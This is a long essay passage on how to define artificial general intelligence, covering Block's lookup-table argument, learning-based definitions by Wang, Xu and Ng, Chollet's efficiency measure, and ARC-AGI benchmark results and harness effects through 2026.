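Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults and choose a different group for each skill. Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, on the grounds that many real tasks need knowledge that people usually get from formal education.

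All three standards are higher than they sound, because they require a system to do well at many things at once. Half of Burnell and colleagues' sample would be above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one person in 11 would be. A system that beats the median on every faculty therefore has a better all-round profile than the great majority of people in the sample, even if it outscores only half of them on each one.

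Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, and many people with degrees would fall short of that. A deaf mathematician could lose much of the 10% for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

One objection is that a definition of general intelligence is bad if most humans fail it. An author can answer that full marks are meant as sufficient proof of general intelligence in a machine, and that a person can have it with a lower score. That is reasonable, but it turns the score into a test for AGI and leaves "general intelligence" undefined. It would also exclude a machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult, so people who hear that AGI is still far away might underestimate what existing systems can do.

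Other defenders of a high bar argue that AGI matters because of what it might do to the world. Most people can't make scientific discoveries or design new weapons, so a machine that only matched the average person would not be what researchers have hoped for or feared. People who disagree about which level deserves the name AGI can still agree on which level a system has reached. Morris and colleagues suggest that Competent AGI fits many existing definitions, while OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Exceptional AGI better.

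The choice of group also depends on whether we compare what people know now or what they could learn. Most adults would lose to a weak chess program because they have never studied the game, and Morris and colleagues would exclude them from the comparison. A fairer test might give an ordinary adult and the machine a month to learn chess and then compare them. The machine would need to be able to learn, and a program with chess built in would have to learn something else.

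## Requiring that the basis of decisions be learned

A person who took a month to learn chess and a program with chess built in might play the same moves. A definition based on results treats them alike. Many people would still say the person found her moves herself, while the program's moves belong to its programmers. On this view, the knowledge behind a system's decisions should come from its own experience.

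### A table of conversations

The best-known argument for looking behind the results comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The table of expert replies described earlier answers single questions. Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. In one version, its programmers prepare it like this:

1. They list everything that the other person might say first.
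2. They write one sensible reply to each remark. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. After each reply, they list everything the other person might say next, write one reply to each of these remarks, and continue until they have covered an hour.

The machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and types the next reply. It responds sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it there.

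Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second in one game and first in the other, and plays each grandmaster's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but we learn nothing from this about how clever he is.

This argument doesn't apply to everything people design. Block expects that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will give it general ways to learn and solve problems. He thinks its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child although her parents produced her. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could do the same things in every possible situation, and one could be intelligent while the other had no intelligence at all.

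### The size of the table

Block considers the objection that the table would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block makes the admittedly arbitrary assumptions that 10^15 of these make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. A list of every such conversation would then have (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, entries.

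The branching version is smaller, because each remark needs only one reply. With Block's figure of 10^15 possible remarks, its size grows like this:

| Remarks by the other person | Replies needed (approximately) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^30 |
| 5 | 10^75 |
| 6 | 10^90 |
| 50 | 10^750 |

If each reply took up one atom, the observable universe's 10^80 or so atoms would run out at the sixth remark.

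More realistic assumptions make the problem worse. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows remarks of up to 500 characters, made mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and counts about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. Even if each reply fitted into a cube one Planck length across (about 10^−35 metres), the observable universe would have room for only 2 × 10^185 of them, too few to cover every possible first remark. For 50 exchanges, McDermott gives a total of about 10^17,500, although raising his per-turn figure to the 50th power gives more than 10^18,000.

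### What an impossible machine can prove

One might object that this table proves nothing because nobody could build it, and any real system that keeps up a long conversation must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing's test in this way. On their reading, Turing never tried to define thinking. He only needed to claim that any machine in the actual world that does well in his test can think, and a machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

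Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If someone defined gold as the yellow metal, we could refute the definition by describing a yellow metal that wasn't gold, even if no such metal existed. Block adds that his machine might also be physically possible. If matter is infinitely divisible, a tape the size of a human head could store any amount of information. The programmers could also restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or imitate someone who often misreads the question and rambles.

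McDermott doesn't think that shortcuts like these would reduce such numbers by much. He also points out that a program sophisticated enough to work without the full table might no longer be trivial.

Block's reply counts against defining AGI by good answers alone. Good answers are still strong practical evidence of intelligence, because every machine we will ever test is too small to contain the table.

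McDermott's deeper objection is that if a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind was intelligent, we can't simply assume that a stored version of it isn't. Programmers often make a program faster by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. In principle, an automatic procedure could do this to the whole model and produce Block's table, without any programmer thinking of a single reply. But McDermott agrees that a table whose replies people had thought up one by one would only pass on their thoughts after a delay.

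*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues against him that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

A footnote in Block's paper makes his argument less useful to people who want to require learning. He imagines that the same table arose by cosmic accident. Nobody would have written its replies, but he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. So Block's objection is to how the machine works, not to where its replies came from. He suspects that the missing "richness" has something to do with general principles of problem solving and learning, and wishes he could say more.

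### Intelligence as adaptation

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has to adjust to its environment without knowing everything it needs to know, and without enough time or memory to work everything out. Block's table should fail this condition because it has a reply ready for every remark, so its knowledge is never insufficient.

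Wang rejects definitions based on the problems a system can solve, because it is hard to say which problems require intelligence. If they all do, "AI" is just another word for computing. If only the problems that no machine can solve yet require it, every success removes a problem from the list, which is why people joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Wang also observes that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

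He therefore prefers to compare a computer with a person over their whole histories. If *P* is everything a system has perceived and *A* is everything it has done, then *A* = *F*(*P*), and the computer should have roughly the same *F* as a person, though their experiences and actions can be quite different. *F* is a policy in the sense used earlier, so it includes how the system's answers change with experience, which a single answer can't show.

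Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, starts from the axiom that any intelligent system can learn. On Xu's definition, a system adapts if two things happen:

- While its environment is fairly stable, its performance tends to improve by some measure.
- Its internal state changes in certain directions.

An AGI is then a computer that can adapt to an *open* environment with limited computing resources and satisfies certain principles. In an open environment, nobody has fixed in advance which problems will come up, and the future may not resemble the past. Xu doesn't specify the principles because researchers disagree about them. Some would include reasoning and planning, while others would add nothing.

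The constant rule fails this requirement because its performance can't improve. A thermostat that learned when its owners get up might count as intelligent on Xu's account, but not as generally intelligent, because its designers chose its one problem in advance.

Xu also uses learning to decide who deserves credit for a solution. A machine may solve a problem because its developers told it how, or because it found a method without anyone changing its code. In the first case, Xu thinks the developers solved the problem. This would explain why people often stop being impressed by an AI program once they see how it works. Xu criticises the levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed for ignoring how a system got its abilities. Under their framework, the best route to AGI might be to write a separate solution for each problem and put them all on one computer, much like MIRI's "Kludge AI".

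Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses animals to make a similar distinction in a 2017 encyclopedia entry on AGI for the forum LessWrong. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Beavers inherit their skill, whereas people can drive cars and do algebra, which are too recent for us to have evolved to do them. Yudkowsky expects an AGI to learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on".

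These accounts mostly require that a system *can* learn, which is different from requiring that it *has* learned whatever it now relies on. A newborn baby meets the first requirement much better than the second, while a trained language model with fixed weights may meet the second better than the first.

### Knowledge that nobody learned

People don't learn everything from experience. Yudkowsky notes that we find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. Evolution presumably gave us some of what we need to walk. A definition of general intelligence that required all of a system's knowledge to come from its own experience would therefore exclude humans.

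Nothing else would be either, because a learner has to expect some patterns more than others before it has any evidence, as Hibbard's example of equally weighted environments showed.

Designers must therefore be allowed to build something in, and Block suggests allowing general ways of learning but not ready-made answers. Many designs fall between the two. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 complete chess programs of very different quality and adds a routine that tries each of them and keeps the one that wins most often. This system starts badly, improves with experience and ends up playing well. But it has learned only which of the 1,000 programs to use, which is about 10 bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), and the programmer supplied everything else. François Chollet's measure is meant to handle such cases by controlling for built-in priors and the amount of experience.

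### Models that have stopped learning

According to Xu, typical machine learning systems show intelligence during training but none when people test them afterwards. This has an odd consequence for two copies of a model, one with learning switched on and the other with it switched off. Until the first copy learns something, both will give the same answer to every question, yet by Xu's account, only the first is intelligent.

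Xu could accept this, since a capacity can be present without showing. The same verdict is harder to accept about a person. Someone whose brain injury prevents her from forming lasting memories may still follow an argument or plan a meal, and most people would call her intelligent.

One could reply that she still learns things for a few minutes at a time, but a language model with fixed weights can do something similar. If a user explains an invented card game and corrects the model's first few moves, it may play better by the tenth. Its play has improved and the conversation record it works from has changed, so it seems to have adapted in Xu's sense. The improvement doesn't outlast the conversation, but Xu doesn't specify how long a change must last.

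Counting such brief changes as learning also makes it easier for Block's table to meet the requirement. The table includes conversations in which somebody teaches Aunt Bertha a card game and her play gets better. The machine's position among the branches also changes as the conversation goes on. To exclude the machine, Xu would have to fill in one of the missing principles or adopt Wang's condition that the system's knowledge is insufficient.

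### Copies of a learner

Suppose a program spends ten years learning medicine, and an engineer then copies it onto another computer. The copy has the same policy as the original and can learn just as well, but it has no experience of its own. It got all its medical knowledge from the engineer. If a system's knowledge has to come from its own experience, the original qualifies and the copy doesn't, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them. Companies that offer language models to the public already make copies like this. They run many copies of the same weights, and hardly any of those copies went through training themselves.

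The copy could perhaps inherit the original's ten years of learning, but so could a table in which the engineer had recorded the original's answer to every possible question. The requirement was meant to exclude such tables. A bee could also inherit a history of trial and error, because natural selection tested its ancestors' hives over many generations.

It seems better to judge a system by how it works now and ignore its history, as Block did with the accidental table. An exact duplicate of an intelligent learner would then be intelligent even if it had come about by chance. McDermott mentions a well-known example, Swampman, a perfect copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms at random in a swamp. The copied medical program also qualifies because, unlike the table, it works out its answers from general knowledge and can learn more.

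Most people would probably agree with these verdicts, but the verdicts depend on what the system can do now. Accepting them means dropping the requirement that a system's existing knowledge come from its own experience, and requiring only that the system be able to learn.

### Learning the wrong thing

Learning doesn't guarantee good judgment. In the earlier example, 10 out of 100 patients needed an operation. Suppose a program starts by guessing and adjusts itself to get as many answers right as it can. If it finds no way to tell the patients apart, it will end up answering "no" every time. Its score will have risen from about 50 to 90, so it has learned something. If its engineers then freeze its weights, it will keep answering "no" for every patient, following a rule it learned from experience.

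The constant rule can therefore meet the requirement that a system have learned the basis of its decisions, but not a requirement that it remain able to learn. If the proportions changed and 90 patients in 100 needed the operation, a program that was still learning would eventually switch to "yes".

The woman who trusts swindlers may also have learned to trust people by living among honest neighbours. Xu allows for this by expecting improvement only in a fairly stable environment. When she first meets swindlers, her environment has changed, and her old lessons may mislead her until she learns new ones.

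However, Xu sets no minimum speed for learning, so a program that needed a million games to raise its winning rate by one percentage point would count as adapting. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence as adaptation, but includes how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses. For Bennett, an AGI must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan useful experiments and learn about cause and effect from them.

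*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in his definition. This would bring the definition closer to how we talk about intelligence in animals and human experts, since we don't admire experts only for their ability to improve. But if success counts, someone has to choose the tasks and the standard, which brings back the difficulties of grading systems by their results.

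### Intelligence without learning

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, denies that learning is necessary. Ng defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate further examples of the same concept. A program that has seen a lawyer's letters, for instance, should be able to write letters that pass for a lawyer's. The definition compares the given examples, *S*, with the generated ones, *Ŝ*:

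Δ = the largest value of |σ(*f*(*S*)) − σ(*f*(*Ŝ*))|, over every *f* in *F*.

- *F* is a set of tests or judges. Each judge *f* gives every item a score from 0 to 1.
- σ combines a judge's scores for a set of items into one number, for example by averaging them.
- Δ is the biggest difference that any judge finds between the two sets.

A system is intelligent with respect to the concept if Δ is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε. Suppose three judges rate how much some letters sound like a lawyer's:

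| Judge | Average for real letters | Average for the program's letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Here Δ is 0.20, so the program passes if the tolerance is 0.25 and fails if it is 0.10.

Ng argues against requiring learning by describing a language model that consistently answers some kind of problem correctly. If we fix its weights and remove all randomness from its calculations, Ng says, it can no longer learn, but its answers are as good as before. By Ng's definition, it is still intelligent about those problems. Learning appears as a change in Δ. If the program's letters improved until the largest difference was 0.05, the program would have learned, but the score of 0.05 would mean the same if it had started there.

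How a system produces its answers doesn't matter either. Ng accepts systems that rely on memorising examples or trying every possibility, and thinks people often underestimate the importance of memorisation. On this view, Block's table would have all the conversational intelligence it seems to have.

Ng also treats intelligence as specific to a concept. For example, Ng cites pigeons that learned, in 15 to 30 days of training, to recognise breast cancer in tissue images with up to 95% accuracy. A pigeon can be good at this even though it can't write code. A more general intelligence can generate examples of a wider range of concepts.

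This definition avoids the problems with copies and frozen models, because two systems with the same outputs always get the same score. But it is very inclusive. Ng counts a species that produces new generations, and a company that keeps making products in the style of its brand, as expressions of intelligence. Even a rule that only returns the examples it was given meets the definition. Every judge would score its outputs and the examples identically, so Δ would be 0, a perfect score, for any concept in any domain.

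Ng could exclude this rule by requiring new examples, or answers to new questions. Such a requirement would fit Ng's emphasis on variety, but the formula doesn't include it.

### What each side has to give up

A definition that requires learning cannot demand that a system have learned all its knowledge for itself, because neither a human nor a copied program would pass. It can still require that the system be able to learn. But then engineers could take away a system's intelligence by switching off its learning, without changing any answer it would give today. The definition would also need a separate standard for how well and how quickly the system learns.

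Ng has to accept that Block's machine would be as intelligent as Aunt Bertha in conversation. Nobody could tell them apart for an hour, but after that the machine would have no replies, while she could keep talking. Block doubts that this is the crucial difference, since people also have limited memories and eventually die.

Ng partly accounts for learning by distinguishing two capabilities. *Synchronic* capability is how well and how widely a system performs at a given time. *Diachronic* capability is how well it can move from the concepts it handles now to a later set. Learning helps with the second, and since a general system will encounter new concepts over time, Ng can agree that it will probably need to learn in practice. But Ng treats learning only as a means to good performance.

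Suppose a program with fixed weights fills in this year's tax returns perfectly, and next year the law changes. Ng and Xu could both predict that the program will start making mistakes. Ng would still say it was intelligent about this year's returns, while Xu would say it stopped being intelligent when its training ended.

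## Requiring that learning be reused on new tasks

A program could keep learning well enough to handle next year's tax law without learning anything that helps with other jobs. Suppose two programs each need 1,000 practice forms to master tax returns, then move on to customs declarations, which also involve names, totals and exemptions. The first needs another 1,000 forms, while the second reuses what it learned and needs only 50. Both can learn, but most people would call the second more generally intelligent.

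The AI researcher Nils Nilsson made this kind of ability the goal of the field in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He thought human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the jobs people do for pay. Instead of a special program for each job, he wanted engineers to build "educable systems", which would start with some basic abilities and learn the jobs afterwards, partly from teachers. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly sees AGI more as the ability to figure out something one doesn't yet know how to do than as knowing how to do lots of things. A bundle of specialist programs might be able to do lots of things, but it couldn't figure out anything its developers had left out.

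Neither Nilsson's phrase nor Byrnes's contrast specifies how quickly a system must learn or how unfamiliar the new task must be. François Chollet, then at Google, tried to quantify both.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can increase a system's skill without improving its ability to learn, either by building in the solution or by supplying an enormous amount of practice. He imagines a program that stores every situation it meets with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, this program could master any video game, and everything it knew would be learned, but it would still be useless at a game for which it had no recordings.

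One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Playing chess well, like scoring well on an IQ test, is stronger evidence of broad ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some broader ability to learn it.

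Chollet therefore wants to test systems on tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers. He distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game shows none, because it never faces a situation it hasn't already covered. A program that has trained on many photos of cats and dogs and can sort new ones shows local generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, and a system that could handle entirely new kinds of task would show extreme generalisation. In 2019, he thought that arguably no AI system had got beyond local generalisation.

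### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. He attributes intelligence only to the learner, not to the "skill program" it produces by training on a task. The skill program then runs in new situations without the learner's help. For example, the procedure that trains a neural network to play a game is a learner, and the finished network is a skill program.

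Like Legg and Hutter's, the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *x*. It also uses K(*x* | *y*), which is that length when the program can consult *y* for free. If *y* already contains most of *x*, K(*x* | *y*) is small. Let *S* be the shortest skill program that does a task well enough, and let *L*₀ be the learner before training. Chollet then defines three quantities, given here in slightly simplified notation:

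- **Priors**, *P* = [K(*S*) − K(*S* | *L*₀)] / K(*S*). This is the share of the solution that the learner contains before it starts.
- **Experience**, *E* = the sum over all training steps of [K(*S* | *L*ₜ) − K(*S* | *L*ₜ, *D*ₜ)] / K(*S*), where *L*ₜ is the learner at step *t* and *D*ₜ is the data it receives. Only information that is relevant to the solution and still new to the learner counts. If the learner fails to absorb a lesson, the same lesson counts again the next time.
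- **Generalisation difficulty**, *G* = K(*S* | *R*, *L*₀) / K(*S*), where *R* is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. This is the share of the solution that is still missing when we put *R* and the untrained learner together.

Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. In training, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on a new point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program succeeds by storing both training points, which the short rule discards, and copying the label of the nearer one, 0.15.

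The learner's intelligence is then:

*I* = the average over all tasks in the range of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here θ is the skill level the task requires, and ω is the value somebody places on reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the learner to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability that the learner goes through it. A learner that reaches the required level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit. Chollet gives a second version, which replaces the required level with the best level each learner can achieve.

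### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose the shortest program that fills in customs declarations well enough is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 500 of those bits, which cover things like reading and adding. The shortest program that handles all the practice forms supplies another 100 bits, leaving 400 missing. So *P* is 0.5 and *G* is 0.4 for both learners.

The fast learner absorbs the other 500 bits the first time it sees them, so its *E* is 0.5. The slow learner needs three passes through them, so its *E* is 1.5. A third program needs no practice because an engineer has written the whole solution into it. For simplicity, let ω and θ be 1 and assume training always succeeds.

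| | Skill | *P* | *E* | *G* | *G* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hand-coded solver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill can't distinguish these three. On Chollet's measure, the slow learner scores half as much as the fast learner, and the hand-coded solver scores 0. The solver contains the whole solution from the start, so *G* is 0, which makes the fraction 0 however well the solver performs. Block's lookup table scores 0 for the same reason. The rule that always answers "no" also scores 0. On most tasks it never reaches the required skill, so no course of training counts toward its score, and on a task where "no" is always right, it contains the solution from the start.

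The measure gives surprisingly little credit for reuse. In the basic version, a learner returns to its initial state before each new task and carries nothing over. Chollet says that the formula could be extended to lifelong learning, but whatever the learner brought from earlier tasks would then presumably count as a prior in *L*₀. Suppose the fast learner had already gained 300 of its 500 missing bits from tax returns. *P* would rise to 0.8 and *E* would fall to 0.2. With only 200 bits still missing, *G* and the score could each be at most 0.2. The learner would need less than half as much experience with customs forms as before, but its score for them would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 or less.

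Chollet could reply that the learner already got credit for this knowledge when it learned to do tax returns. That is reasonable for a measure of efficiency. But someone who mainly cares about reuse would do better to add up the experience a learner needs for a series of tasks, because that total falls whenever one task helps with the next.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet published the formula alongside a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle.

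The test is meant to control *P*, *E* and *G*, though it doesn't calculate them. The tasks rely only on "Core Knowledge", which some psychologists think humans have from birth. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as the ability to count and compare small numbers. Each task comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. Every task is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance.

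*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the early results. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5%, partly by training its model further during the test. Enlarging language models had achieved little, but OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, made clear progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined more rules in each task, so people needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The foundation says frontier models then improved on that test too.

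Some of this progress may have come from practice. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the ARC format, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a "new" task will probably resemble one the model has already seen. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

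### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experimenting.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine earlier discoveries. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI system for exploring unknown environments, describes this as a test of whether an agent can turn its discoveries into efficient plans. For example, a player might learn on one level that a switch opens a door, learn on the next that blocks slide until they hit a wall, and then have to slide a block onto a switch. The benchmark therefore tests the reuse of learning within a game much more directly than its predecessors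 did.

The games are meant to have little in common. To check this, the designers asked whether one program that solved two games could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check is a practical version of the comparison based on K(*x* | *y*).

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that every human can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter.

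The score for a level is the square of the human number of actions divided by the AI's number of actions. If the human took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. To save money, the official test stops a model at about five times the human number of actions. Later levels carry more weight. A model can think for any length of time between actions without affecting its score, because only actions count.

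### Scores in 2026

A model needs a harness to play, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. The scores below depend heavily on the harness.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
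| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The first row shows how much such small scores depend on which human player the models are compared with. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original March results, which compared models with the second-best of ten players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* compares models with a player near the middle of those who finished the level, and puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The July figures are in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which rounds Opus 5's score to 30.2%.

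ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. With OpenAI's context management and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected even a model that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

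Astra was less efficient with money than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 a game plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. Chollet's 2019 paper also allows efficiency to be measured in computation, time, energy or risk, and the ranking of people and machines may depend on which measure we choose.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a tiny improvement on the 99.9% scored with OpenAI's context management, but a large one on the 62.7% scored with the Standard harness.

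### The model or the whole system

The Standard harness lets a model write notes to itself and keep them throughout a game. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit the context window. The model's weights are the same with both. If Astra reuses what it learned on level one much better with the Provider Adapter, we have to decide whether the ability belongs to Astra or to Astra and the harness together.

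One argument for testing the model with as little help as possible is that the test partly measures memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report the foundation published before the games came out, listed memory among the new abilities they would require. A harness that manages a model's memory arguably performs part of the task being tested. Using the same simple harness for everyone also makes it easier to compare companies.

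The human testers, however, kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot her reasoning after every key press would probably do badly too, but we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't learn. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history.

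The harness's two features clearly helped Astra, but they don't produce a score of 99.9% by themselves, so Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates their role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same features in July and scored 38.3%, although the comparison is rough because OpenAI ran that test itself. The features seem to matter more than how long Astra thinks. With them, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no extended reasoning, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% without them.

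According to The Decoder, Chollet considers a harness unfair if someone made it for the test or put knowledge of the test's format into it. He considers general settings that every customer can use fair if the company reports them and the cost. His formula supports this distinction. A general-purpose memory contains nothing about the games, so adding it to the learner barely changes *P*. A harness with a strategy for a particular game raises *P*, and the credit for that strategy belongs to whoever wrote it.

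In the foundation's early experiments, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few known games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation also released a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. This is one reason the foundation never officially reports scores on public games.

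It therefore seems best to attribute reuse to the whole system, as long as nobody has built knowledge of the task into any part of it. We would also have to say which system we mean, because Astra can do different things in different harnesses. In a third harness, it could write and run code. In a maze game, it wrote programs to find its way, then to fight guards, then to predict patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

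None of this shows whether a system can use what it learned in one game to play another. The notes last for one game, and the designers tried to make the games as different as possible. A system could get a perfect score without using anything it learned in earlier games.

### Preparing for a known format

The formula can't be computed exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for everything. Chollet always intended people to use approximations, and he admitted that his first test didn't measure how hard its tasks were to generalise to. ARC-AGI-3 produces a number by counting actions, but this measures only experience within the game, not what a model learned before it began.

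This makes preparation difficult to detect. A company could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The model would then need few actions in a real game, and its score would look like quick learning. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and giving them different mechanics from the public ones. It also says its official leaderboard should discount gains from targeting the test. But it can't inspect everything that goes into a company's training, and the format is now well known. A score of 99.9% is strong evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules in games of this kind, but weaker evidence about tasks that look nothing like them. ARC Prize points out that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

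People also have relevant experience, since many adults have played video games. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but no one can give a person and a model the same prior experience.

Chollet suggested another kind of test in 2019, which would come closer to measuring the reuse of earlier learning. Developers would train a system on a game. Examiners would then give it secret variations with new rules, let it use what it had already learned, and measure how much practice it needed to play each one well. For example, a system that had mastered Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, a game of the same type.

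### Who chooses the tasks and the machine

Someone has to choose which tasks to include and set ω for each. If one system learns languages quickly and another learns spatial puzzles quickly, that choice can determine which is more intelligent. Chollet accepts this and calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He compares intelligence to physical fitness. We call a person fit if she can climb mountains and swim across lakes, even though her body would be useless on Venus. He therefore recommends tasks that matter to humans, and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of one absolute scale for everything.

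Bennett makes a more basic objection, which applies to both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's. Both measures treat intelligence as a property of software, but software does nothing until something runs it. If *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour and *f*₃ is the environment that determines success, the result is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). Changing *f*₂ can change the result while the software stays the same. Bennett calls the idea of a separate software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland.

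The choice of machine can distort Chollet's formula. Hibbard's method of building a machine that favours one program works here too, and can make the customs solution *S* only one bit long. The hand-coded solver still contains *S*, but copying it from there also takes at least one bit. So K(*S*) and K(*S* | *L*₀) are both 1, *P* is 0 and *G* is 1. The solver has no experience either, so the formula divides 1 by 0 and no longer gives a finite score to a program that deserved no credit.

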